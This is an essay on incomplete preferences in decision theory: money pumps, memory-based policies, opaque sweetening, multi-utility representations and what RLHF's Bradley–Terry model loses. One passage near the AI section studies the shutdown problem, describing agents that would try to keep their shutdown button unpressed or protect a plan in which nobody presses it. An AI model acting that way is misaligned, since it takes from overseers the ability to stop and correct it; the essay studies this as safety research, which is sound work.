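Step 3 relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Options she has already passed up therefore make no difference.

The argument supports a precautionary rule that you shouldn't give up an option if you might end up with a worse version of it and can't end up with anything you prefer to it. Someone who follows this rule keeps A+, and the recruiter gets nothing. But Gustafsson constructs a money pump that exploits people who follow the rule.

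Suppose the bonus on A is $1,000, and the job-seeker's gap is so wide that no bonus of up to $1,000 on either job would give her a preference between the two. The recruiter will make up to four offers and stop as soon as she accepts one.

| Her decision | What she ends up with |
|---|---|
| Accept offer 1 | Job A with $500 |
| Accept offer 2 | Job A with no bonus |
| Accept offer 3 | Job B with $500 |
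| Accept offer 4 | Job B with no bonus |
| Refuse every offer | Job A with $1,000 |

She knows all this in advance, so she starts from the last offer and works backwards.

- *Offer 4.* She has to choose between B with no bonus and A with $1,000. She prefers neither, so she might take either.
- *Offer 3.* If she refuses B with $500, she might end up with B and no bonus, which is worse, and she can't end up with anything she prefers. So she should accept.
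- *Offer 2.* She knows that if she refuses, she will accept offer 3. So she is really choosing between A with no bonus and B with $500. She prefers neither, so she might take either.
- *Offer 1.* If she refuses A with $500, she might end up with A and no bonus, which is worse, and she can't end up with anything she prefers. So she should accept.

She therefore pays the recruiter $500 to keep job A, although she could have kept the job and the whole bonus by refusing every offer. Gustafsson thinks the example matters even if nobody ever meets such a recruiter, because whether your preferences are rational shouldn't depend on which situations you happen to face.

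A lot depends on this argument because his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, in the forms that expected utility theory needs, all assume completeness.

### Remembering what you turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) proposes a simple defence. The agent follows a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. If the job-seeker gives up A+ for B, she then refuses to swap B for A, because she has already turned down A+.

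The policy also defeats the recruiter with four offers. Once the job-seeker has refused B with $500, she won't accept B with no bonus, so she will keep A with $1,000 if she reaches offer 4. And once she has refused A with $500, she won't accept A with no bonus at offer 2. So she can safely refuse the first offer, since she will end up with either A and $1,000 or B and $500. She prefers A with $1,000 to A with $500, and she doesn't consider B with $500 worse than A with $500.

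Thornley also shows that the policy never makes her choose against her preferences, provided her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what is coming and plans for it. Suppose it did after she turned down X and had to choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because she prefers X to Y, but she prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, she also prefers X to Z. She could therefore have foreseen that both Y and Z were worse than X, and she would have kept X.

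People with circular preferences have no such defence. They can avoid exploitation by refusing to trade, but at some point they have to refuse something they prefer to what they have. An online post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, defends such refusals. Its example is a person who sees that somebody is trying to exploit her and is willing to choose what she likes less at one stage if she ends up better off. Thornley's policy is easier to accept because it doesn't require anyone to choose what they like less.

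*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns a similar idea into a formal rule. At each point, the agent considers the plans she now finds acceptable and rules out any that was earlier worse than another of them. Petersen proves that nobody can force an agent who follows this rule into a sure loss, and that she won't choose one even when her preferences would allow it. The result also covers choices whose outcomes depend on chance, and it doesn't require transitive preferences, as long as no cycle of preferences and indifferences contains a strict preference.

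### Is it a mistake to be guided by the past?

Gustafsson considers a policy of this kind, on which you stick to a plan unless you prefer to abandon it. He agrees that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required people to follow this policy, but he doesn't think it does. He finds it hard to see what would be irrational about abandoning a plan if you don't prefer sticking to it.

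Suppose two job-seekers with the same preferences both have job B, and the recruiter offers each of them plain A. The first gave up A+ to get B, and the second has had B all along. On Thornley's policy, the first should refuse and the second may do as she likes, even though they face the same choice. Gustafsson would say the first is worrying about a sunk cost. She can't get A+ back, so it shouldn't influence her now.

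Sunk costs are a problem when they make people choose what they like less, as when someone sits through a dull film because he has paid for the ticket. Thornley's policy never makes the job-seeker choose a job she likes less. It only helps her choose between two jobs when she prefers neither, and Gustafsson agrees that she may then choose either one. So it isn't irrational for her to refuse plain A.

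He could reply that this isn't enough. If she is also permitted to accept plain A, his five steps still imply that she was irrational to give up A+, and he thinks this is so even if she was certain that she would stop at B. But in that case the first swap just exchanges A+ for B, and he has no objection to that exchange on its own. His conclusion seems less plausible than the claim that rational people may take their earlier choices into account, so this is a reason to reject separability.

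In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley also argues that people with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time. He uses a puzzle about choosing between a scuba holiday and a safari to suggest that the connection between what we prefer and what we may rationally choose is less simple than people usually assume. Under Thornley's policy, for example, the job-seeker shouldn't take plain A after giving up A+, even though she doesn't prefer B to A.

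The job-seeker might instead come to prefer B once she has chosen it, as people often do. Gustafsson would count this in his favor, because she would have avoided the loss by giving up the preferences he was criticizing, whereas under Thornley's policy she keeps her preferential gap.

The policy does require her to remember what she turned down. A forgetful person could still lose her bonus, and so could a committee whose members change between meetings and keep no minutes. Someone with complete and transitive preferences could avoid this loss without any record. But someone without them can avoid it by keeping notes, so the risk of forgetting is hardly a reason to invent a ranking.

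A record of the past can also narrow an agent's choices. Suppose the job-seeker gives up A+ for B, then gets a surprise offer of A. She has to refuse it, although she has no preference between A and B. Petersen calls this trammelling, and some critics worry that after enough surprises the agent would act as if her preferences were complete. He proves that trammelling has a limit when jobs fall into groups and she can compare any two jobs in the same group but none from different groups. However many surprises she gets, she remains free to choose among at least as many jobs as there are groups.

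This result doesn't cover the job-seeker, because her jobs don't fall into separate groups. She can compare both A and B with a version of A that pays an enormous salary, but she can't compare A with B. Petersen's proof leaves open how far surprises could narrow her choices.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the narrowing happens at the very start, when an agent who follows Petersen's rule picks a plan. From then on, in his view, she behaves as if she had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen's example of a hungry and thirsty mule suggests an answer. The mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off for the water. A model on which it prefers hay would therefore be wrong about what the mule values.

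### A dollar in a closed box

Incomplete preferences face a second problem, which memory can't solve because it involves only one choice. In the philosopher Caspar Hare's case, the prizes are a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. You don't prefer either prize to the other, and adding a dollar to either wouldn't change that. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which prize goes into which of two boxes, closes them, and adds a dollar to the left one. You may take one box.

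| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Egg and $1 | Album and $1 |
| Right box | Album | Egg |

Here is an argument for taking the left box. Each box gives you an even chance of the egg and an even chance of the album, but the left one also gives you a dollar. If we write e for the value of the egg, a for the value of the album and d for the value of the dollar, the expected values are:

- Left: ½(e + d) + ½(a + d) = ½e + ½a + d
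- Right: ½a + ½e

The left box is better by d, whatever e and a are.

If the coin landed heads, you are choosing between the egg with a dollar and the album. If it landed tails, you are choosing between the album with a dollar and the egg. You have no preference in either case. So you already know that you wouldn't prefer the left box if you could see into both, and it seems odd to prefer it just because you can't.

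The arguments disagree because only the first keeps the value of each prize the same whether the coin landed heads or tails. The left box is ahead by e + d − a if the coin landed heads and by a + d − e if it landed tails. These add up to 2d, so at least one is positive. Anyone who gave the egg and the album a single value each would therefore prefer the left box in at least one of the two cases. This doesn't follow in the second argument, where the album might be worth more if the coin landed heads and the egg might be worth more if it landed tails.

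Several rules for choosing with incomplete preferences require you to take the dollar. One is to prefer a gamble if it has the higher expected value on every reasonable way of valuing the prizes. Another is stochastic dominance, which Francis and Gustafsson discuss in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025). Roughly, you should prefer one gamble to another if, for every prize, it gives you at least as high a chance of getting something at least as good as that prize, and for some prize a higher chance. The left box meets this condition. For instance, it gives you an even chance of getting something at least as good as the egg and a dollar, while the right box gives you no chance of that.

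Other rules let you leave the dollar behind. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* examines the Never Worse Principle, which says you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. In either case, you have no preference between the boxes' contents, so the right box never does worse and you shouldn't prefer the left one. Doody argues that any plausible theory that includes this principle and allows incomplete preferences will violate transitivity.

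The conflict arises because you prefer the left box with the dollar to the same box without it, and you should presumably be indifferent between the two boxes without the dollar, since they give you the same chances of the same prizes. If your preferences are transitive, you must then prefer the left box with the dollar to the right one. Doody adds that agents with intransitive preferences are open to money pumps, although he thinks agents with incomplete preferences are too.

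On balance, it seems better to take the dollar. If incommensurability is vagueness, or if several rankings are rationally permissible, the left box is the better choice on every acceptable way of comparing the egg with the album, and it would be strange to switch comparisons depending on how a coin landed. Someone who believes in true incomparability has less reason to agree, because she thinks that no comparison between the prizes is correct and so there is none to hold fixed.

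Preferring whatever has the higher expected value on every reasonable weighting can also mean, more surprisingly, preferring a gamble to an option that neither of the gamble's outcomes beats. Suppose again that any weight on security from 40% to 60% is reasonable. As the weight rises across that range, A's score rises from 5.0 to 6.0 and B's falls from 5.8 to 5.2. A third job, C, scores 5.3 for both security and creativity, and so 5.3 at every weight. Neither A nor B is better than C at every weight. But the expected score of a coin toss between A and B rises from 5.4 to 5.6, so the toss is always better than C. On this rule, the job-seeker should prefer the toss to C, although she knows that she will end up with a job she doesn't prefer to C.

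*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) proposes an axiom that forbids this. Negative Dominance holds that if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. It allows you to take the dollar, because you prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but it rules out preferring the coin toss to job C. Lederman proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, this axiom conflicts with the independence axiom. He develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence.

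Complete preferences would remove the conflict, which may be another argument for completeness. Lederman himself raises this possibility in *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023), which starts from a related puzzle about a woman who loves both things in very different ways. But removing the conflict doesn't give the job-seeker a reason to choose a weight of 45% over 55%, and nothing else in her puzzle does either. She still has to give up a plausible principle about gambles, and the best candidate may be Negative Dominance, since the toss between A and B does better than C on every weighting she thinks reasonable.

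### Would advanced AI systems have complete preferences?

Money pumps also appear in arguments about what advanced AI systems will be like. According to these coherence arguments, an agent will pursue strategies that are worse by its own standards unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. On this view, advanced AI systems won't pursue such strategies, so we should expect them to maximise expected utility and therefore to have complete preferences.

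Writers on AI safety have often cited theorems to support the first premise, but Thornley checked them and found that none of them supports it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments are, but they concern an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem links expected utility to avoiding policies that do worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments come closest to supporting the premise, but they depend on assumptions such as separability.

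The philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the wider argument. According to Harris's summary of his paper, Bales considers three claims false: that AI systems will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what an agent that maximises expected utility will do.

Developers work hard to make their systems competent, but this puts pressure only on weaknesses that affect performance. The first claim sounds reasonable because losing money for nothing is incompetent. However, money pumps are rare, and anyone predicting what training will produce has to take that into account. Gustafsson can ignore their rarity because he is asking what rationality requires.

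The second claim fails if Thornley's policy works, since an agent could then have gaps in its preferences and still avoid exploitation. Gustafsson himself calls his argument for continuity only "almost a money-pump argument", because it shows that the agent would pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small change in its chances, not that it would certainly lose. As for the third claim, if we know only that a system maximises expected utility, we still don't know which outcomes it gives a high utility.

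Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents* that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them. Suppose an agent holds A and can get A+, which is A with a bonus, only by accepting B first. If it swaps only for things it strictly prefers, it will refuse B and miss the bonus. It would do better by committing in advance to both swaps. This is a good objection to agents that consider one swap at a time, but an agent that plans ahead could see that B leads to A+ and make both swaps without ranking A against B.

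Some researchers want to give AI systems preferential gaps so that people can turn them off. Thornley proved that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer that its shutdown button be pressed or prefer that it stay unpressed, and that an agent with either preference will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. He proposes to give the agent a preferential gap instead, so that it has no reason to interfere with the button. Wentworth's objection is more serious here than it was for the mule, because an agent that had picked a plan in which nobody presses the button might then protect that plan. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, solve the shutdown problem with a form of trumping, in which an instruction to shut down takes priority over any gain from the task. They want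 incomplete preferences for a different purpose, to let the system learn from people who can't rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building AI systems as tools whose preferences are coherent only locally, so that no single utility function represents them.

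## Can richer mathematics represent incommensurable values?

Building an agent with preferential gaps, or describing a person who has them, requires a way to represent the gaps. A single utility function can't do this because it assigns each option a real number, and of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. If each of the job-seeker's offers has a number, then the numbers, taken at face value, imply that she either prefers one job or is indifferent between them.

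This limit is exact, but narrower than it sounds. A utility function u represents someone's preferences faithfully if, for all options x and y,

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y).

Only complete preferences have a faithful utility function. But we could ask for less. A one-way utility respects every preference the agent has, and may add others:

if x ≻ y, then u(x) > u(y), and if she is indifferent between x and y, then u(x) = u(y).

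Agents with gaps usually do have a one-way utility.

### Filling in the gaps

In 1930 the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved that we can extend any incomplete ordering to a complete one without reversing any of its strict preferences. For a finite list of options, the method is simple:

1. Find a gap, say between A and B, and add the preference A ≻ B.
2. Add whatever transitivity now requires. Anything at least as good as A must be better than anything that B is at least as good as.
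3. Check that this never contradicts an old preference. Suppose we had to add X ≻ Y, but Y ≽ X already held. Then B ≽ Y, Y ≽ X and X ≽ A, so B was at least as good as A all along, and there was no gap to fill.
4. Repeat until no gaps remain.

(For infinite lists, the proof uses the axiom of choice.)

The job-seeker prefers A+ to A and has a gap between B and each of them. Leaving ties aside, her preferences have three extensions: A+ ≻ A ≻ B, A+ ≻ B ≻ A, and B ≻ A+ ≻ A. Numbering the jobs 3, 2 and 1 in any of these orders gives a one-way utility. Since A+ has a higher number than A, B can't have the same number as both. Any such utility therefore puts B below A+ or above A, and she has neither preference.

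*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann 1962) develops a theory of this kind for lotteries, in which the one-way utility of a lottery is still the average utility of its prizes. Any fixed weight on security strictly between 40% and 60% gives the job-seeker such a function. An agent that maximises it will never choose an option when she prefers another on offer, because the preferred option has a higher utility. The agent can therefore act acceptably in a hard choice, but it can't tell from the utilities that the choice is hard.

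Some incomplete orderings don't have even a one-way utility. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) construct one in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, but their construction needs uncountably many dimensions. If the set of options is finite or countable, a one-way utility always exists.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that if Isaiah Berlin was right about plural values, then "no consistent utility function can represent human values completely". This is true if "represent completely" means represent faithfully and if conflicts between values leave some options unranked against each other, which plural values alone don't guarantee. But Spizzirri also writes that value pluralism denies that a total ordering of states exists. By Szpilrajn's theorem, at least one total ordering respects all of someone's preferences, and usually many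 do. A pluralist should object instead that nothing in the person's values favours one of these orderings over the rest.

Wang claims that if an AI system could solve a decision problem by maximising a weighted sum, the problem was by definition not hard. This is too strong, because a system that put a 55% weight on security would choose job A, and the job-seeker has no preference against A. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more careful and conclude only that utility functions at best approximate people's preferences.

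### A set of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that completeness was an appropriate idealisation, or even a convenient one. According to McCarthy and colleagues, they also envisaged replacing the single utility with a vector of numbers but didn't develop the idea. Economists have since developed it into the multi-utility representation, which uses a set U of utility functions:

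x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

The agent is indifferent between two options, x and y, if they have equal utility on every function. She strictly prefers x to y if x is at least as high as y on every function and higher on at least one. She has a gap between them if x is higher on one function and y is higher on another.

Every transitive preference relation has a representation like this, as long as each option is at least as good as itself. To prove this, for each option z, let u_z(x) be 1 if x ≽ z and 0 if not. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x ≽ z whenever y ≽ z, so x scores at least as high as y on every function. If x ≽ y is false, then x scores lower than y on u_y, which gives 0 to x and 1 to y.

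These functions of 0s and 1s just keep a record of the ordering, and nobody would mistake them for points of view. More interesting sets arise from lotteries. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, a paper published in 2004, kept von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms and dropped completeness. If p(z) and q(z) are the chances of prize z in two lotteries, the result is

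p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(z)u(z) ≥ Σ q(z)u(z) for every u in U.

So most of expected utility theory still holds. The agent averages utilities over prizes as before, but once for each utility function. The theorem covers any finite list of prizes and many infinite ones, although the infinite case needs a fairly strong continuity axiom. Dubra and colleagues asked whether a weaker axiom would suffice, and McCarthy and colleagues showed that the weakest candidate isn't enough when there are infinitely many prizes.

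### The two jobs again

Job A scores 8 for security and 3 for creativity, and job B scores 4 and 7. If w is the weight on security, their total scores are:

- A: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w
- B: 4w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 3w

A scores higher when 8w > 4, that is, when w is above 0.5. Suppose again that the job-seeker accepts any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and that U contains one function for each weight. Some of these functions rank A above B and others rank B above A, so she has a gap.

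If A's security changes to s and everything else stays the same, A scores higher than B when sw > 4, so A overtakes B at a weight of 4/s.

| A's security (s) | A overtakes B at a weight of | Her preference |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 0.606 | B |
| 8 | 0.5 | None |
| 8.2 | 0.488 | None |
| 9 | 0.444 | None |
| 10.1 | 0.396 | A |

With a security of 8.2, job A is better than the original version at every weight she accepts, but it still isn't better than B at a weight of 0.4. The representation therefore passes the small-improvement test without any special provision for it. The two jobs become comparable only if A's security rises to 10 or falls to about 6.7.

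The two functions for w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 represent the same preferences as the functions for the whole range. Each job's score changes linearly with w, so a job that is ahead at both ends is ahead everywhere in between. McCarthy and colleagues prove a general version, which closely follows a result of Dubra and colleagues. Roughly, two sets of functions represent the same preferences if and only if we can build the same functions from each by adding constants, taking sums with positive weights and taking limits.

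This matters if we want to read the functions as parts of the agent's mind. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* suggests that we can interpret incomplete preferences as the rankings shared by a whole family of complete ones. But we can't tell from the job-seeker's preferences whether she is torn between two outlooks or finds a whole range of weights acceptable. Some functions in the set may not even be reasonable outlooks. In the proof with 0s and 1s, u_A gives A and A+ the same score, although everyone agrees that A+ is better. *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations* (2020) studies a stricter version, in which every function in the set must be a one-way utility by itself. The functions for weights strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 meet this condition.

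Gaps in preferences can also come from beliefs. We could represent these gaps with a single utility function and a set of probabilities, as in the model that fits Cettolin and Riedl's results.

### Keeping the objectives apart

Some AI researchers use vector-valued rewards, which give an option one number for each objective. The usual way to compare two vectors is Pareto dominance:

x ≽ y if and only if rᵢ(x) ≥ rᵢ(y) for every objective i.

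This has the same form as the multi-utility formula, but the numbers stand for different things. Each function in the job-seeker's multi-utility representation is an overall ranking that already weighs security against creativity, whereas the vector lists security and creativity as separate numbers, with nothing to relate them. Job A is (8, 3) and job B is (4, 7), so neither dominates, and raising A's security to 10.1 or even 1,000 wouldn't change that. In effect, Pareto dominance allows every weight on security from 0 to 1, including 0, at which security counts for nothing.

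Pareto dominance can therefore leave two options unranked even when everyone prefers one of them. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option does better on one objective, so both are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option dominates them.

Wang also objects that Pareto optimality can't distinguish incommensurability from equality. In the fruit example, one shopper is indifferent between a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges, while another shopper finds them incommensurable. Both bundles are Pareto optimal for both shoppers, because switching from either bundle to the other means giving up some apples or some oranges.

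This objection doesn't apply to a set of utility functions. For the first shopper, an apple is worth exactly one and a half oranges, so every function in her set gives the two bundles the same total. The second shopper might accept any value from one orange to two. If an apple is worth one orange, the bundle with three apples is worth 7 oranges and the other is worth 8. If an apple is worth two, they are worth 10 and 9. Her functions rank the bundles differently, so she has a gap. Wang agrees that unanimity among several weightings can distinguish equal value from a gap.

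An AI system could still lose the distinction when it chooses. If it reports only which bundles are acceptable, it will report both bundles for both shoppers. Anyone who wants to know whether a shopper was indifferent has to look at the functions, or improve one bundle slightly and ask again.

Some people may also think that unanimity restricts exact equality too much. If the job-seeker accepts more than one weight on security, two jobs can be exactly equal for her only if they match in both security and creativity, because jobs that differ in either have equal scores at one weight at most. Very different jobs can still be equal if they differ only in things she trades off at a settled rate, such as pay and the cost of commuting. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects fit this pattern, since they reported indifference mostly between similar gambles.

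An agent with several utility functions also needs a rule for which options it may choose. Benavoli and colleagues describe two. The first rejects an option only if some single alternative beats it on every function. The second accepts an option only if it comes top on at least one function. The rules agree about A and B but can differ about a third job, C, which scores 5.3 at every weight. C beats A when the weight on security is below 0.46 and beats B when that weight is above about 0.57. Neither A nor B beats C at every weight, so the first rule accepts C. But C never beats both at once, so the second rule rejects it. The second rule seems better here, because A or B is better than C at every weight the job-seeker accepts.

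### Does this capture parity?

If incommensurability is vagueness, each function in the set is one way of making "better job" precise. If it comes from several permissible rankings, each function represents one of those rankings. In either case, incommensurability is just disagreement between the functions, so the set represents it completely.

Chang holds that options on a par are comparable, unlike incomparable options, but multi-utility represents both as disagreement among the functions. Asking whether a large enough improvement would make one option better than the other, as it does when A's security passes 10, doesn't tell them apart, because people who believe in incomparability also accept that it can. Raz, for example, can agree that law is a better career than playing the clarinet badly for no pay.

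Chang also says, in a passage that Wang quotes, that technology can allow for incompleteness without allowing for hard choices. If the job-seeker gave herself a new reason by committing to a secure life, as Chang thinks she could, we could record the result by narrowing her weights to between 0.55 and 0.6. But the original set wouldn't show that she could do this, or how it differs from discovering that she had been wrong about security. This objection is fair if Chang is right about commitment, but it concerns how preferences change, which a single utility function doesn't represent either.

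The end points raise a different difficulty. We gave up the exact weight of 0.5 because nothing in the job-seeker's values fixed it, but 0.4 and 0.6 are just as exact, and nothing in her values fixes the lower one at 0.4 rather than 0.39. As a result, she has a gap when A's security is 9.99 and none when it is 10. A range of end points would have the same problem, because that range would have end points too. The larger set is still an improvement in practice, because a wrong end point gives wrong answers only near the edges of the gap, while a single weight gives an invented answer everywhere inside it.

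### Intervals and conditional preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two other ways to represent incomplete preferences. One gives each option an interval of utility instead of a number. If l(x) is the bottom of the interval and h(x) is the top, then

x ≻ y if and only if l(x) > h(y).

Options whose intervals overlap are unranked. *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences Over Risky Alternatives* (2008) gives axioms under which a version of expected utility theory works with intervals.

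Over weights from 0.4 to 0.6, A's score runs from 5.0 to 6.0 and B's from 5.2 to 5.8. The intervals overlap, so the job-seeker has a gap, as she should. But if A's security rises to 8.2, its new interval runs from 5.08 to 6.12 and overlaps with the old one, so by this rule she has no preference between job A and the same job with more security. Even if A's security were 10.2, its interval would start at 5.88, which is high enough to beat B but too low to beat the original A. The rule fails here because an interval doesn't record which score goes with which weight.

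Benavoli and colleagues discuss a related model in which a person with utility ν selects z over y only if ν(z) > ν(y) + σ, where σ is a threshold, and declines to rank them when their utilities differ by σ or less. They present it as a model of limited discernment, distinct from incomparability that needs several utilities to represent. It is better suited to a coffee drinker who can't taste one grain of sugar than to a job-seeker who notices every dollar.

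The other proposal is the conditional preference network, or CP-net, which doesn't use utilities at all. It consists of statements about one feature at a time, with everything else held equal. Suppose a job-seeker tells us:

- I prefer a secure job to an insecure one.
- I prefer creative work to dull work.
- If the job is secure, I prefer to live in the capital.
- If the job is insecure, I prefer to live near my family.

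She prefers one job to another if we can turn the worse job into the better one by changing one feature at a time, where each change is an improvement according to one of the statements. In symbols, x ≻ y if and only if there is a chain y = z₀, z₁, …, zₙ = x in which each step is such an improvement.

These features make eight possible jobs, which form 28 pairs. The four statements rank 22 of the pairs and leave 6 unranked. One unranked pair is a secure, dull job in the capital and an insecure, creative one near her family. A CP-net is compact, and it can express a preference about location that depends on security, which a simple weighted sum can't. However, it ignores amounts, so the job-seeker can't use it to say that a large gain in security would make up for slightly duller work. A pair may also be unranked only because nobody asked her about it.

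### When one value always comes first

Real numbers can also fail for the opposite reason, when an ordering has no gaps but is too rich. Suppose that liberty trumps wealth and that both can take any real value. Then

(l, w) ≻ (l′, w′) if and only if l > l′, or l = l′ and w > w′.

This is the lexicographic order, so called because dictionaries order words by their first letter, then by their second, and so on. It is complete and transitive. Yet Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued utility function represents it:

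1. Suppose that u did. For every level of liberty l, more wealth is better, so u(l, 1) > u(l, 0).
2. There is a rational number between any two different real numbers. So for each l we can pick a rational number q(l) between u(l, 0) and u(l, 1).
3. If l′ is greater than l, then (l′, 0) is better than (l, 1), so q(l′) is greater than q(l). Each level of liberty therefore has its own rational number.
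4. But there are more real numbers than rational numbers, so there can't be enough to go round.

The earlier utility function for liberty and wealth relied on there being a smallest possible gain in liberty, but in Debreu's case gains can be arbitrarily small. A one-way utility doesn't help either, because the order already ranks every pair of options.

Richer numbers can represent this order. The real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that any positive number, added to itself enough times, exceeds any number you name. Non-Archimedean utilities lack this property. Let ε be positive but smaller than every positive real number, and set u(l, w) = l + εw. No amount of wealth can then make up for the smallest loss of liberty. Any two of these numbers can still be compared, however, so they represent trumping rather than incommensurability. If the job-seeker put security first,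 she would prefer A, and creativity would matter only between equally secure jobs.

### Is a single reward enough?

The same question has come up in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to maximise its total numerical reward. *Reward Is Enough*, by David Silver and colleagues, argued in 2021 that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough*, which defends vector-valued rewards, made up of several numbers instead of one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with Vamplew, because a single number can't represent incomplete preferences.

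The two sides may be talking about different things. Silver's claim is about what a system can learn to do. If the system's behaviour only has to avoid going against anyone's preferences, a single number is usually enough, because a one-way utility never recommends an option that the person ranks below another available one. Vamplew's side is right if the system also has to record which trade-offs its users haven't settled. Engineers who combine safety and speed into one reward can't recover the two scores from the total, and they have to retrain the system if they change the weights.

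Reward has a second limitation, which has nothing to do with gaps. The standard formula adds up a reward for each step,

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T),

where s is the state and a is the action. Suppose we want a system to keep its promises. On Monday it promises to help either Ann or Ben, and on Tuesday it helps one of them. If Tuesday's reward depends only on whom it helps, the totals for the two ways of keeping the promise (Ann then Ann, Ben then Ben) add up to the same sum as the totals for the two ways of breaking it. So the two ways of keeping the promise can't both have higher totals than the two ways of breaking it. We can solve this by including Monday's promise in the description of Tuesday's state. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that engineers have to do this for everything in the past that matters. A utility function over whole histories doesn't have this problem,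 but it still can't represent gaps.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Michael Bowling and colleagues (2023), gives the exact conditions under which a single reward is adequate. An agent's goals must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, including completeness, and a further condition on how its preferences carry over from one moment to the next. The theorem therefore can't show that people's values fit into a single reward unless we already know that people's preferences are complete, or ought to be.

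Spizzirri accepts that systems with several objectives can represent plural values, but argues that they only postpone the problem. When such a system acts, it has to choose one option, and it can do so only by using a hidden weighting, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person. He says that choosing arbitrarily would mean giving up the claim that the system is aligned with human values. That doesn't follow, because if the job-seeker really has no preference between A and B, a system that picks A for her hasn't gone against anything she values, though she may have wanted to make the choice herself.

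Richer representations are also learnable, at least in simple cases. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two utilities who selected every option that was best on at least one of them. Between an option with utilities of 9.47 and 3.05 and one with 7.25 and 1.79, she selected only the first, which was higher on both. Between the first option and one with utilities of 9.1 and 8.88, she selected both, since each was higher on one utility. From 100 choices among 60 options, a program set up to fit two utilities recovered both of them, up to changes of scale that made no difference to her choices. This was possible because the simulated person was free to answer "both".

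## What is lost when AI learns values from comparisons?

Unlike that simulated person, the annotators whose comparisons train AI systems usually have to pick one option. Developers then turn the annotators' choices into scores. Either step can lose information about what people value.

### From picks to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback typically goes like this:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt.
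2. An annotator picks the better answer.
3. The developers train a reward model, which gives every answer a single score, to predict such picks.
4. They train the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the way it wrote before.

Step 3 needs a link between scores and picks. The usual one is a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(x) and r(y) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

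P(the annotator picks x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is three points ahead wins 95% of the time.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Suppose an annotator picks an answer that the model scored one point below the other. Under the formula, that choice had only a 27% chance, so training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's. If the chosen answer was already three points ahead, the adjustment is about fifteen times smaller.

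As Zhao explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the picks determine only differences between scores. If we added ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt, the formula would make the same predictions. So a high score means only that an answer is better than some other answer to the same prompt, not that it is good.

The method makes a different assumption at each stage:

- *The forced pick.* Every label names a winner, so an annotator with no preference still has to supply one.
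- *The single score.* Numbers are always ordered, so the scores form a complete and transitive ranking whatever the annotators picked.
- *The formula.* The chance of a pick depends only on the difference between two scores. If annotators split evenly between two answers, the answers have to be equally good.
- *Pooling.* One set of scores has to serve every annotator, so any disagreement between them counts as noise around a shared ranking.

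The labels also leave out reasons, so annotators who rank answers alike for different reasons supply identical data.

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the picks. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that this method still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. The method treats the language model's own probabilities as scores, so it inherits the same assumptions.

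### Three histories of one choice

Suppose a record shows only that somebody chose a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. Wang describes three ways this could have happened:

- She preferred Lisbon all along.
- She found the two cities incommensurable and picked Lisbon arbitrarily.
- She found the choice hard at first, thought about it further, and came to prefer Lisbon.

An AI system should learn different things from the same label, depending on how she made the choice. If she picked arbitrarily, she might as easily pick Barcelona next year. If she came to prefer Lisbon by thinking it over, she will probably choose it again, but a system that assumes she always preferred it will misunderstand her earlier choices. Wang concludes that a system trained on such labels can't reliably learn what she values.

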